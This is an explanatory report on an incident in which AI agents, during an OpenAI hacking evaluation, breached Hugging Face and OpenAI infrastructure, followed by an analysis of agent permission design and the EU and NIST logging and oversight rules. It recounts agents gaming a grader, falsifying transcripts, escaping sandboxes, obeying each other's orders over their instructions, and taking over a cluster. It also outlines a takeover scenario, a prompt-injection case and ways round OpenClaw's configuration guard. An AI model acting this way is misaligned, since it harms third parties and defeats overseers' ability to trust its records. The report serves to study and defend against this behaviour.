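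Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how they had obtained it. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days trying to defeat the check they expected by swapping the target software for an easier version, altering their transcripts or interfering with the grader itself.

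The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this search. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. The next day agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

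About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the grader or its code. This was the main motive for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts was the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely.

Many agents stopped at once early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later, before it or OpenAI knew where the attack had come from. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

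### Administrator access to a research cluster

Agents also worked against OpenAI's own systems. Beginning on 9 July, some replaced a trusted piece of test software in the package service with a version they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran their version. On 13 July, agents regained administrator rights over the service.

The most serious access came on 19 July. Agents broke out of their sandboxes and took full control of the host machine. In a separate test, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used them to regain administrator access to the service. Agents also gained administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster that ran research sandboxes. From there they obtained credentials for the systems that store OpenAI's secrets, manage identities in its cloud account and build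 its software. They also created connections that may have exposed part of the internal network to the internet. OpenAI has since said that five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code that day.

A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials, and this time OpenAI stopped the test. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas agents had used for messages. Later that day, they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents. They then rebuilt the cluster.

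Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using the main model's family had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version that was still in light use. They had missed it even though the developer had full control of its own machines.

### Why the agents behaved this way

Impossible tasks were one cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer. An agent with a solvable task could usually finish before it began looking for other ways to pass.

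Training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received full credit. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, which its tools did not allow. It gave itself full control of the machine, set the time that way and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model. It also traced the improvised message boards to training that rewarded agents for using an approved tool to work together.

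Agents kept working after they had the answers because of their mistaken belief about the grader. Messages from other agents then weakened what restraint they had. One agent paused because it reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted an order, with a six-minute deadline, to go ahead. The first agent treated the order as authorisation and continued.

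A few agents refused to take part. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner from a hijacked machine, but another vetoed the idea as social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it.

OpenAI also blames missing safeguards. Its monitors, which read models' written reasoning, did not cover these tests. The company says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Using the same instructions and harness as customers could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the test by a factor of more than 100.

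Both figures probably overstate how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident, and an agent with a different plan might write down less of its reasoning. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research finished three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring system in October 2026 and reported new weaknesses.

The outage was an accident, but the attack was misaligned behaviour. The agents had instructions to use only the named weakness, and many wrote that their actions were out of bounds. No outsider had manipulated them, but they manipulated each other, so an investigator who read only one transcript might have mistaken another agent's order for an attacker's prompt injection.

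### What happened to the transcripts

At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. In one test, the transcript showed the output "SPOOFTEST" after a command that should have printed "REAL". The earliest false entries, on 9 July, added invented text to a command's real output. By 11 July, agents could make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another.

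All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but subtle ones would have been harder to find. Setting up the deception also left traces earlier in the same transcript. Agents tried to remove old entries too, usually to hide that they had seen a calculated flag. They deleted logs inside their own sandboxes, and often wrote that the real record was probably somewhere else. It was, and the investigators found no case in which an agent had changed a past entry in it.

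OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. But the transcripts it gave the investigators contained false entries, so either the graders and monitors use a different record or OpenAI missed those cases. This matters because a developer investigating an incident has to know which of its records the agents could reach.

In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the reasoning behind the tampering concerned the automated grader, not people. Agents also often planned ways around automatic security checks, but they rarely and only weakly discussed hiding from people. They described the deception openly in their written reasoning. Someone who read only the list of commands could still have been misled, whatever the agents intended. In October METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully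 as any critical security system.

### How far the investigation reached

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They had about 1,300 transcripts and could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. This is good evidence that they saw most of the activity on the main board.

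The investigators agreed to cover 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from the last week of that period. Their scope excluded the training runs in May, the takeover of the research cluster on 19 July, and OpenAI's safeguards and response. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for what happened on the cluster, although the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

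The investigators also had far too much text to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the analysis, although the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught these agents making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents they were studying. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Relying on the model is less of a problem for message counts than for judgements about motive, which the arguments about the incident mostly depend on.

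### A step towards loss of control, or very elaborate cheating?

Cotra is more alarmed and has said, speaking personally, that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases typically involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file. Here more than a thousand agents worked for days on shared projects, passed their findings to successors and researched how to falsify the record. Cotra expects that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on a developer's machines outside the developer's control. METR was already studying this danger before the incident, in a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that became its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

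The other reading is that the agents went to absurd lengths to pass a test. They did not seek power for its own sake, plan beyond the test or try hard to hide from people. OpenAI relies on this reading when it explains the causes, and its technical report describes the incident as an outlier produced by a rare combination of events. But the company also calls the incident a "warning shot" and says models' current abilities could allow a real loss of control.

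Anthropic has faced a similar dispute. According to a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company sent Congress a letter attributing incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later retreated from the letter.

The evidence on motive favours the second reading. Nearly all the agents in the busiest hour wanted information about the grader, and different instructions greatly reduced the behaviour in OpenAI's later tests. A wish to pass does not by itself explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the grader worked. But many of those agents believed they had already disqualified themselves, and their training had rewarded cooperation.

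But Cotra's argument applies even to agents that don't want power. An agent that wants only a high score still has an incentive to control whatever produces or checks the score, and inside a developer that includes much of the infrastructure. Cotra told Axios that focusing only on stronger sandboxes is a losing battle, because more capable agents with the same motives will look for new holes. Removing impossible tasks and giving agents a safe way to stop would address the motive. OpenAI is now training models to report broken tasks and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, but the incident can't show whether this will work.

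### Why METR judged Anthropic's risk to be low

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low" as of July, up from "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR published its review of this part of the report on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

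A low rating can quickly go out of date if it depends on the model being unable to carry out a plan, since that model or its successor may learn how. Good monitoring might still work with a somewhat better model. Sixteen days after this review, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate.

### From administrator access to catastrophe

In Cotra's takeover scenario, AI agents first establish a rogue deployment inside an AI company. They disable or deceive the systems that would detect them, while the company keeps supplying computers and training better models, which join the rogue agents and help them expand. Over time the company hands more of its work to AI, until the agents control the company and the development of later models. If governments and armed forces depend on the same models by then, the agents could seize power.

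| Step | Seen at OpenAI by July 2026? |
|---|---|
| Agents get out of their sandboxes and onto the internet | Yes |
| Agents meant to be separate work together | Yes, about 1,200 on the main board |
| Agents gain administrator access to the developer's machines | Yes, to the package service and a research cluster |
| Agents falsify records | In part, in small tests aimed at a grader |
| Agents keep a hidden presence after a clean-up | In part: later agents regained access with keys left in storage, but no hidden group is known |
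| Agents disable the monitors that would detect them | No |
| Agents copy model weights, or deliberately shape later models | No |
| Agents control the company's work | No |
| Agents seize power or cause mass deaths | No |

The table may make progress look steadier than it was. An agent can control a cluster that runs test sandboxes without having the company's model weights. The later steps would require agents to deceive people for months, but these agents worked for days and recorded their plans in plain language. Each later step also gives staff another chance to notice the agents and shut them down.

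Some of the "no" entries are weak reassurance, though. The agents did not disable the monitors that read their reasoning, but those monitors weren't running on the tests. The agents also did not set out to influence later models. But the main model had trained while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet through the package service, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced this kind of behaviour. Ordinary training can therefore pass workarounds from one generation to the next without any agent planning it.

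An agent can cause a serious accident in far fewer steps. The PocketOS agent deleted a company's live data and backups with a single request, and an agent with administrator access to a developer's cluster could destroy far more. The agents at OpenAI continued until 19 July, when the security tool, which they had not disabled, raised its alert. This time the staff who received the alert stopped the test.

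## Keeping control settings out of the agent's reach

The agents at OpenAI had to break into the systems that limited them, but in early 2026 an OpenClaw agent could edit its own settings with a tool that OpenClaw's developers had given it. The developers made several attempts to restrict the tool, which left gaps, and by September they had removed its ability to edit those settings.

### How OpenClaw's guard fell behind

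The tool, called gateway, could read OpenClaw's settings, change some or all of them, install updates and restart the service. An owner who wanted a cheaper model could leave the change to the agent. But the same settings determined whether the agent had to ask before running a shell command. According to OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the agent could use the tool to silently turn off that requirement. The developers wrote a fix on 27 March and released it in version 2026.3.28.

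OpenClaw's source code from April shows a guard on the tool. When the agent proposed an edit, the guard computed the full settings that would result. It compared the old and new values of six protected settings, all concerning shell commands, and blocked the edit if any differed. It also blocked edits that would turn on an option that OpenClaw's security audit lists as dangerous, and allowed all others.

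An OSV advisory of 25 April lists many settings that the guard did not cover, including the sandbox rules, the switch that enables plugins, the Gateway's login and encryption, and limits on file access. Version 2026.4.20 protected these too, along with settings that appear in more than one place. An owner can set a rule for all agents and override it for one of them, so a guard that checks only the general rule will miss a change to the override.

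The developers maintained the longer list by hand, and it soon fell behind as settings were added, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), published on 5 May. A manipulated model could still change how commands ran, where the Gateway forwarded credentials and what policies the owner had set, and these changes survived a restart. Version 2026.4.23 reversed the rule, so the tool could change only a few listed settings, which covered the prompt, the model and whether the agent answers in a group chat without being mentioned.

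None of the three advisories reports an actual attack. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, by 8 September the tool could not write any settings and had no restart action of its own. The restart action was back by late October, but OpenClaw allows it only when the owner requests it or has scheduled it.

### Why a list of forbidden settings goes out of date

The April guard used a denylist of settings the agent may not change, and its replacement used an allowlist of settings it may change. The two can have the same effect when first written, but if a new setting is added later, the denylist lets the agent change it by default and the allowlist does not.

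Suppose a new version adds 40 settings, five of them sensitive, and the developers remember to put only four of the five on the denylist. The agent can now change the fifth, and the mistake is likely to go unnoticed, possibly until an attacker finds it, because every ordinary request still works. With an allowlist, the agent can't change any of the 40 until a developer adds them. Sooner or later it will fail to change a harmless one, the owner will complain, and a developer will add that setting to the list.

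This mistake is common enough to have its own entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, CWE-184, "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs". VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.4.23* lists the OpenClaw flaw under that entry.

According to OSV's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.3.22* (2026), earlier versions of OpenClaw treated an empty allowlist as if nobody had set one. An owner who emptied the list to revoke every permission could therefore end up restoring them.

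An allowlist can also permit something too powerful. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that IBM researchers carried out on two commercial agent products in 2025. One product limited its agent to a list of ordinary terminal commands and banned their risky options. But two of the permitted commands had little-known features that could start other programs, which let the researchers run any code on the machine. OpenClaw's short list has a milder version of this problem, because it lets the agent change its prompt settings, which can change how it behaves.

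### Two ways past the guard

The guard covered only one tool, so an agent with an unrestricted shell can bypass it by editing the settings file directly. The guard can still prevent accidents and stop a manipulated model that uses the guarded tool. It is a real barrier only if the owner has also put the agent in a sandbox or removed its shell and file tools.

OpenClaw now keeps a change history that detects direct edits to the file, either as they happen or at the next start. It records which settings changed, but not their values. The history is stored in a database on the same host, so an agent with an unrestricted shell could alter the history too.

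An agent can also have a setting changed officially, by asking a separate setup agent that can perform only a fixed set of operations, such as changing one value or installing a plugin. At the end of August, OpenClaw required the owner to approve every such request in the operator interface. By 8 September, requests went through without approval if the agent had Full Access, meaning unrestricted use of commands and files. Many agents have Full Access by default.

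An agent that can run any command could edit the file anyway, so an approval prompt would cause delay without adding much protection. But according to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*, explicitly selecting Full Access also authorises these changes for an agent whose shell the owner has disabled, which owners can easily overlook. That agent could then get a plugin installed that runs code on the host.

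Owners can require human approval for every change by setting autoApproveChanges to false. An agent can't remove that restriction through the setup agent without a person's approval, and the Gateway checks the agent's authority again just before each change.

### Where three other designs draw the line

NanoClaw runs each agent in a container and lets it edit its own memory and standing instructions freely. The agent must request an administrator's approval to install software permanently or to add a server that gives it new tools. The administrator receives a card with the details and the agent's stated reason. If the administrator approves a software request, the host changes the configuration, rebuilds the container and tells the restarted agent to check the result. The agent can read the container's configuration and the harness's source code but can't write to either.

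NanoClaw's approval step controls which changes persist, but it doesn't control what the agent runs during a session. The agent can install a package in its workspace for one session without approval, so a malicious package could still do damage in that time. NanoClaw also keeps no approval record or version history for edits to memory and instructions.

Hermes mainly restricts dangerous actions. Its file tools refuse to write to SSH keys, cloud credentials and several other stores of secrets, even if the owner approves. Shell commands that match a list of dangerous patterns go to a second model, which allows or blocks the clear cases and refers the rest to the owner. A few commands, such as wiping the whole file system, stay blocked even if the owner has turned approvals off. Hermes also stops the agent from restarting its own gateway, because the restart could kill the agent's command before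 it finishes and start a loop.

But Hermes leaves its main settings file writable. That file contains the setting that turns approvals off, and changes to it take effect immediately. Nous Research also warns that the shell runs under the same user account as the file tools, so it can overwrite files that those tools are blocked from changing. Nous Research describes the write restrictions as protection against accidents, and recommends containers and operating-system permissions for restraining a hostile agent.

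NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox, has the strictest design of the three. According to NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent*, NemoClaw locks the file restrictions when it creates the sandbox. It keeps OpenClaw's settings in a directory that the agent can't change, and checks a hash of that directory to detect tampering. When the agent tries to reach an unlisted network address, the operator approves or denies the request.

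NVIDIA says that even a manipulated agent can't relax its own policy, but this is the vendor's own description. A locked policy also doesn't prevent all harm, because a plugin can do damage without changing any setting. The malicious plugins that Niu and colleagues tested still worked on NemoClaw.

| Design | The agent changes freely | Needs approval | Closed to the agent's ordinary tools |
|---|---|---|---|
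| OpenClaw with Full Access, October 2026 | Files, and most settings through the setup agent | Broader authority to change settings | Writing settings with the gateway tool |
| NanoClaw | Memory, standing instructions, workspace | Permanent packages, new tool servers | Container configuration, harness source code |
| Hermes | Most files, including its main settings | Risky shell commands | Stored secrets, catastrophic commands, restarting its own gateway |
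| NemoClaw (vendor's description) | Work inside the sandbox | Unlisted network addresses | OpenClaw's settings, file and network policy |

### Permissions for a self-maintaining agent

None of these designs gives a complete set of permissions for an agent that looks after a small firm's server at night, when nobody is on call. A reasonable division would be:

| Part of the system | What the agent may do | Reason |
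|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Change freely, except for the owner's rules | Most of its work is here, and the owner can undo mistakes from a snapshot |
| Packages | Install in a disposable container; ask before a permanent installation | A package can run any code, and a permanent one affects every later session |
| Service restart | Restart the services it maintains; ask a separate program to restart its own harness | Many repairs need a restart, but the agent can't supervise its own |
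| Schedule | Add jobs that expire, up to a limit; leave the owner's checks alone | A job keeps running after the conversation that created it |
| Credentials | Use narrow keys without seeing them | A copied key still works after the owner stops the agent |
| Control settings | Propose changes only | They determine what the agent may do in every other row |
| Logs | Read and add entries | An agent that can delete entries can hide a mistake, even by accident |
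| Backups | Create copies and test them; never delete them | They are the last remedy when every other safeguard fails |

An agent can use a key without seeing it if another program adds the key to each request. NanoClaw's agents are instructed to write a placeholder where the key would go, and a separate vault replaces it with the real key as the request leaves. This stops the agent from leaking the key, but not from misusing it as the PocketOS agent did, so each key also needs narrow permissions.

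The schedule row should be stricter for an agent that reads email or web pages from strangers. OpenClaw recommends denying such agents the scheduling and gateway tools altogether.

The limits on deleting logs and backups make it harder for an agent to fix full disks, which are among the most common faults it has to handle. The owner can set a fixed rule for removing old copies and have a program outside the agent's reach carry it out. Similarly, OpenClaw's agent can permanently delete the copies kept for undoing an update only if the owner has requested or scheduled the deletion.

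### Enforcing the permissions

The operating system can enforce most of these permissions if the agent's commands run under one account, the harness runs under another, and the administrator account owns the control settings. Writing the permissions into AGENTS.md would not be enough, because the model could ignore them. The owner also has to protect the folder that contains the settings, because on Linux an account that can write to a folder can usually delete a read-only file there and replace it.

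An agent with root access can bypass all of these protections. Owners often grant it because installing software or restarting a database requires it. It is safer to let the agent run only a few specific commands as root, such as the one that restarts the web server. Some commands can start other programs, a weakness that Eykholt and colleagues exploited, so the owner has to check that none of the allowed commands can do this.

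Shared services can also give the agent more power than its own account has. Docker, which runs containers, normally runs as root. An agent that can send Docker commands can start a container with the host's whole disk attached, then edit the settings from inside the container. OpenClaw prevents its sandboxes from mounting Docker's control socket and several system folders, but it uses a denylist, which blocks only the paths it lists. At OpenAI, agents took over the package store, another shared service, and used it to reach other systems.

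Read-only system files protect the operating system from bad edits and from packages that overwrite parts of it. The owner can replace the whole system image at each update, so the agent never needs permission to change it. But an urgent security update has to wait until someone builds and installs a new image.

A snapshot saves the state of a disk so that the owner can restore it later. It can bring back a deleted folder but can't undo a sent email, and a snapshot taken after a bad edit contains that edit. The agent must also be unable to delete the snapshots. For example, another machine can log in to the server and fetch the snapshots, so that no key on the server gives access to the fetched copies.

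That other machine can also run a watchdog, a program that tests the service from outside and compares the control settings with a copy the owner approved. If they differ, the watchdog can alert the owner or revoke the agent's keys. It should read the settings from a copy of the disk, because if the server calculates the settings file's hash, an agent with root access could send back the approved version's hash instead.

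### Approvals granted by habit

Several of these permissions depend on someone reading requests before approving them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a test of whether users catch dangerous commands, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, according to the software developer Simon Willison, the company running the study replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. According to Hyrax, their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user, caught 89% of the dangerous commands.

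Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless, though they knew they were being evaluated. The gap is still too large to dismiss, and it suggests that a prompt before every command is a poor safeguard.

People seem to review requests more carefully when the requests are worth reading. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, which describe what the agent intends to do. An owner should therefore require approval only for a few important decisions, such as a change to the control settings, and let a classifier or a sandbox handle routine commands. To reduce the number of prompts, Hermes can propose permanent approval for commands that an owner often allows, but it never does so for recursive deletions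 or changes to credentials, however often the owner has approved them.

A classifier is less suitable for protecting the control settings than file permissions, which can stop the agent from writing to the settings file without relying on anyone's judgement. In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and a missed command could be one that turns the classifier off.

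Even a careful person can approve something harmful if the screen doesn't show everything the agent reads. Eykholt and colleagues hid instructions in bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The text was invisible on the normal web page, but the agent read it in the underlying file. The product's developers had assumed that anyone who asked the agent to look at a bug report consented to whatever it did next.

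### Tools that an untrusted party built

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why inspecting a program's source code may not reveal what the program does. The lecture was about compilers, which turn source code into programs a computer can run.

Thompson described a compiler with two hidden changes. The first makes it add a secret password that always works when it compiles the program that checks passwords. The second makes it add both changes to any new version of itself that it compiles. The attacker can then delete both changes from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads that code will find nothing wrong, but any compiler they build from it with the altered compiler will still contain both changes.

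After an agent has had root access to a server for a year, it may have installed or replaced the programs that list files, display logs and calculate hashes. If the owner uses those programs to check whether the agent has tampered with the server, the result depends on the agent's work. The owner needs tools from elsewhere, such as those on a clean system on a separate disk or on a new server built without copying any programs from the old one.

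Even an honest agent can cause this problem. For example, it might write a backup test that checks only whether each archive opens, not whether the files inside are intact. The test would pass a backup with damaged files, and the agent might sincerely cite that result as evidence. Agents can also substitute their own checks deliberately, as OpenAI's agents did when they replaced the test software.

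An owner can sometimes trust a tool despite Thompson's argument. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later showed that a second compiler from an independent source can expose the trick. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, uses the result to compile the same code again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. The test works only if the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick, so the tester still needs a tool that the suspect party didn't make.

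### The case for broader access

Every restriction can delay a repair. Suppose the firm's database stops at three in the morning because it has reached its connection limit, which is set in a system file the agent can only read. With write access, the agent could raise the limit within minutes. Without it, the agent has to ask the owner and wait, and if the owner wakes at seven, customers will have been without the service for four hours.

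Restrictions also take up people's time. If an agent asks for 40 approvals a day and each takes 30 seconds, the owner spends about 120 hours a year on them. Sandboxing reduces the number of prompts, but Anthropic calls it "high-maintenance" because the owner has to configure each new capability. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a substitute for constant prompts that approved the routine 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

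These drawbacks are a good reason to give the agent more freedom over the services it maintains, especially on a server that the owner can rebuild quickly and that holds no valuable keys. The owner could also let the agent make some changes that revert automatically unless a person confirms them within a few hours. The agent could then raise the database limit at 3 a.m., and the owner could keep or reject the change at breakfast.

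The same arrangement would be unsafe for control settings, because an agent can do permanent damage in an hour without logging or a sandbox. But locking these settings should seldom delay a repair. For example, an agent can fix a database that has run out of connections by raising the connection limit, without turning off the audit log.

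## Rules, records and responsibility

Most owners are free to decide how much control of a server to give an agent. The law limits that choice for certain kinds of work, and after an accident a court may examine what the owner, the harness's developers and the model's provider each did to prevent it. Legislators rarely had self-administering agents in mind when they wrote these rules, so it is often unclear how the rules apply.

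### Which agents do the European rules cover?

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these systems include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics and migration, and AI built into products that fall under EU safety law. An agent that only repairs an online shop's server belongs to neither group, but one that ranks job applications is normally high-risk, whether or not it also looks after its own server.

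The European Union's AI Act also classes safety components of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, but an agent that restarts databases is probably not one. The Act's recitals give fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example, and exclude components used only for cybersecurity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, further narrowed the meaning of "safety component".

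Someone who runs an OpenClaw agent at home has no duties as its user, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. It also exempts most free and open-source software unless someone puts it to a high-risk use. The Act also does not cover research and testing before release, so its high-risk rules would not have applied to OpenAI's July 2026 tests even if the company had run them in Europe.

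These exemptions don't cover a firm that sets up an OpenClaw agent to rank job applicants. By giving a general-purpose agent a high-risk purpose, the firm takes on the duties of a company that builds high-risk systems. The original developer normally has to provide the firm with information, unless the developer expressly ruled out high-risk use, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

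### Who must keep records, and for how long?

If the firm instead buys a finished recruitment agent from a software vendor, the Act calls the vendor the "provider" because it puts the system on the market under its own name, even if another company supplies the model. The firm is the "deployer" because it uses the system under its own authority.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people recognise when a system poses a risk or has changed substantially, and help the deployer monitor it. Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer.

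These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the recruitment agent and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly, so an agent that rewrites its own harness could end its exemption.

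By default, OpenClaw keeps its log files and audit ledger for at most 30 days. The baseline for US federal civilian agencies is much longer, at six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). Thirty days can also be too short for an investigation. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, cites detection delays of 72 and 84 days.

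The Act prescribes what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains that for other systems, the vendor has to decide what to record based on the system's purpose and risks. A sensible log for the recruitment agent would cover every ranking and every edit to the harness, with the account that made it.

Article 12 also doesn't specify who may write to the log. The firm could hold six months of records in a file that the agent can edit, and still appear to comply. Article 15 requires protection against tampering by "unauthorised third parties", but that phrase doesn't seem to describe the system itself.

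CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives stricter guidance, according to Help Net Security. It treats the logging system as critical to security and the output of AI tools as derived data, not an authoritative record of events. Parnes, an executive at a security company, similarly treats an agent's account of its own actions as a claim, not evidence.

### Who must be able to intervene?

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The vendor must build in the means of oversight where technically feasible, or specify measures for the firm to take. The overseers must be able to notice anomalies, override or reverse the system's output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 26, the firm must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority to do this.

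The requirement for a safe halt is hard to meet when an agent runs its own machine, because the agent could restart, or a leftover script could keep rejecting applicants. Article 14 doesn't expressly forbid a system from having access to its own stop mechanism, but a firm would struggle to show that its oversight was effective if the agent could edit the stop command.

The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness is a weak safeguard, judging by Anthropic's test, in which people approved most of the dangerous commands. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification.

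### When does an edited agent become a new system?

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. For a recruitment system, the vendor carries out this assessment itself. Article 43 requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

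The EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the vendor determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* describes this learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. That could include an agent with fixed weights that edits its own harness, though the text doesn't mention this case.

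For the recruitment agent, the rules would probably work as follows:

| Edit by the agent | Described in advance? | Effect | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends a download's time limit within a set range | Yes | None on compliance | No new assessment |
| Installs a minor system update | No | None, if tests confirm it | No new assessment |
| Rewrites the prompt that ranks applicants | No | May change accuracy or bias | New assessment |
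| Deletes logs after one day to save space | No | Breaks the record-keeping duties | New assessment, and a breach until someone reverses the edit |
| Starts ranking current staff for dismissal | No | New purpose | New assessment |

A vendor probably could not avoid new assessments by declaring that the agent may change anything, because Recital 128 requires the vendor to have specified and assessed the changes in advance. A short list of editable settings, each with a permitted range, would fit the exception much better. OpenClaw's allowlist is similar but would be too broad, because it includes the prompt.

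It is also unclear who bears the duties after an agent makes an unplanned edit. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the vendor's obligations, but the Act doesn't specify whether a modification the agent made unasked counts as the deployer's. The deployer can argue that the vendor sold an agent capable of the edit, and the vendor can reply that the deployer gave it write access.

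### Administrators and the records of their own acts

Human administrators can also alter the records of their own acts. The usual safeguard is separation of duties, which means that the person who runs a system does not control the records that others use to check it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes this principle in Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Federal systems above the lowest risk level must meet the five controls below, and many private organisations adopt them voluntarily.

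| Control | Requirement | Application to an agent on its own host |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Divide conflicting duties between people or roles | The agent maintains services, and another role manages auditing |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised changes | The agent's account can't alter or delete entries |
| AU-9(4), access by a subset of privileged users | Let only some privileged accounts manage logging | Administrator rights over the server don't extend to its logs |
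| CM-3, configuration change control | Review, approve and record changes | The agent proposes changes to control settings |
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Enforce limits on who can make changes | The settings belong to an account that the agent can't use |

In its explanation of AU-9(4), NIST warns that someone with privileged access who is also the subject of an audit may make the audit unreliable by blocking it or changing its records. The rule applies whether or not anyone suspects that person of dishonesty. The explanation closely fits an agent that administers its own machine. A default OpenClaw installation would fail all five controls, because the agent works under the account that owns the settings and the transcripts.

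Such controls also depend on giving the agent its own identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, funds research on agents' identity alongside work on industry standards and open protocols. The first paper from a related NIST project on identity drew more than 600 responses. In October, Booth and three colleagues published the project's ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

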